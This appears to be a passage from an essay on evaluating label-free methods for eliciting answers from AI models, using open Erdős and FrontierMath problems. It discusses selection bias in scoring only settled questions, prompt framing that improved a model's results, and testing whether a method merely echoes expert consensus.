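The questions that get answered early are not a random sample of the open ones. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes attempts on a list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 problems listed as open. The team had solved four and found old, forgotten solutions to nine more, so most of the 13 had already been solved. In May, another DeepMind team reported solving 9 of 353 problems, a set limited to those already written in formal logic.

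Most of Erdős's problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which Quanta Magazine describes as more accessible to language models than other areas of mathematics. Nie and colleagues note that some of their questions may be unsolved only because few people have tried. The first questions settled will probably be ones in accessible fields that have had little attention and have answers that are easy to check.

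Scoring only the questions settled so far creates the same problem as scoring only those the reference answered correctly. The two are more alike when AI systems settle the questions, because a question is then scored only after some model has answered it correctly. If the label-free method uses a similar model, its score will again come from questions that suit it.

A developer can limit the selection bias by fixing the list of questions in advance and reporting how many remain open. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) offers its curated set of open mathematics problems partly as a "denominator" of this kind, so readers can see how common AI successes are. Suppose a label-free method answers 100 open yes-no questions, 40 are settled within two years, and the method was right on 32 of those. Its accuracy is 80% on the settled questions but could be anywhere between 32% and 92% on the full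 list.

Even a partial set of answers could show whether one method elicits more than another from the same model. Two AI enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress on an Erdős problem if they told it that nobody knew the answer. They got further by making the problem sound easier, and used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve one for which nobody could find an earlier proof. If a change of prompt alone made the difference, the earlier failures were failures of elicitation, and detecting them didn't require a supervised reference. This is an anecdote, and a controlled test would need to try both prompts on the same model, across many problems and with equal numbers of attempts. It would also need proofs, or a large number of yes-no questions, because a single "yes" or "no" is too easy to guess.

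Evaluators could also use open questions to test whether a label-free method just repeats expert opinion. Most mathematicians believed Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart, until an OpenAI model found a counterexample in May 2026. A method that repeated the consensus would have called the conjecture true. An evaluator who used the consensus as the label before then would have penalized a method for correctly calling the conjecture false.
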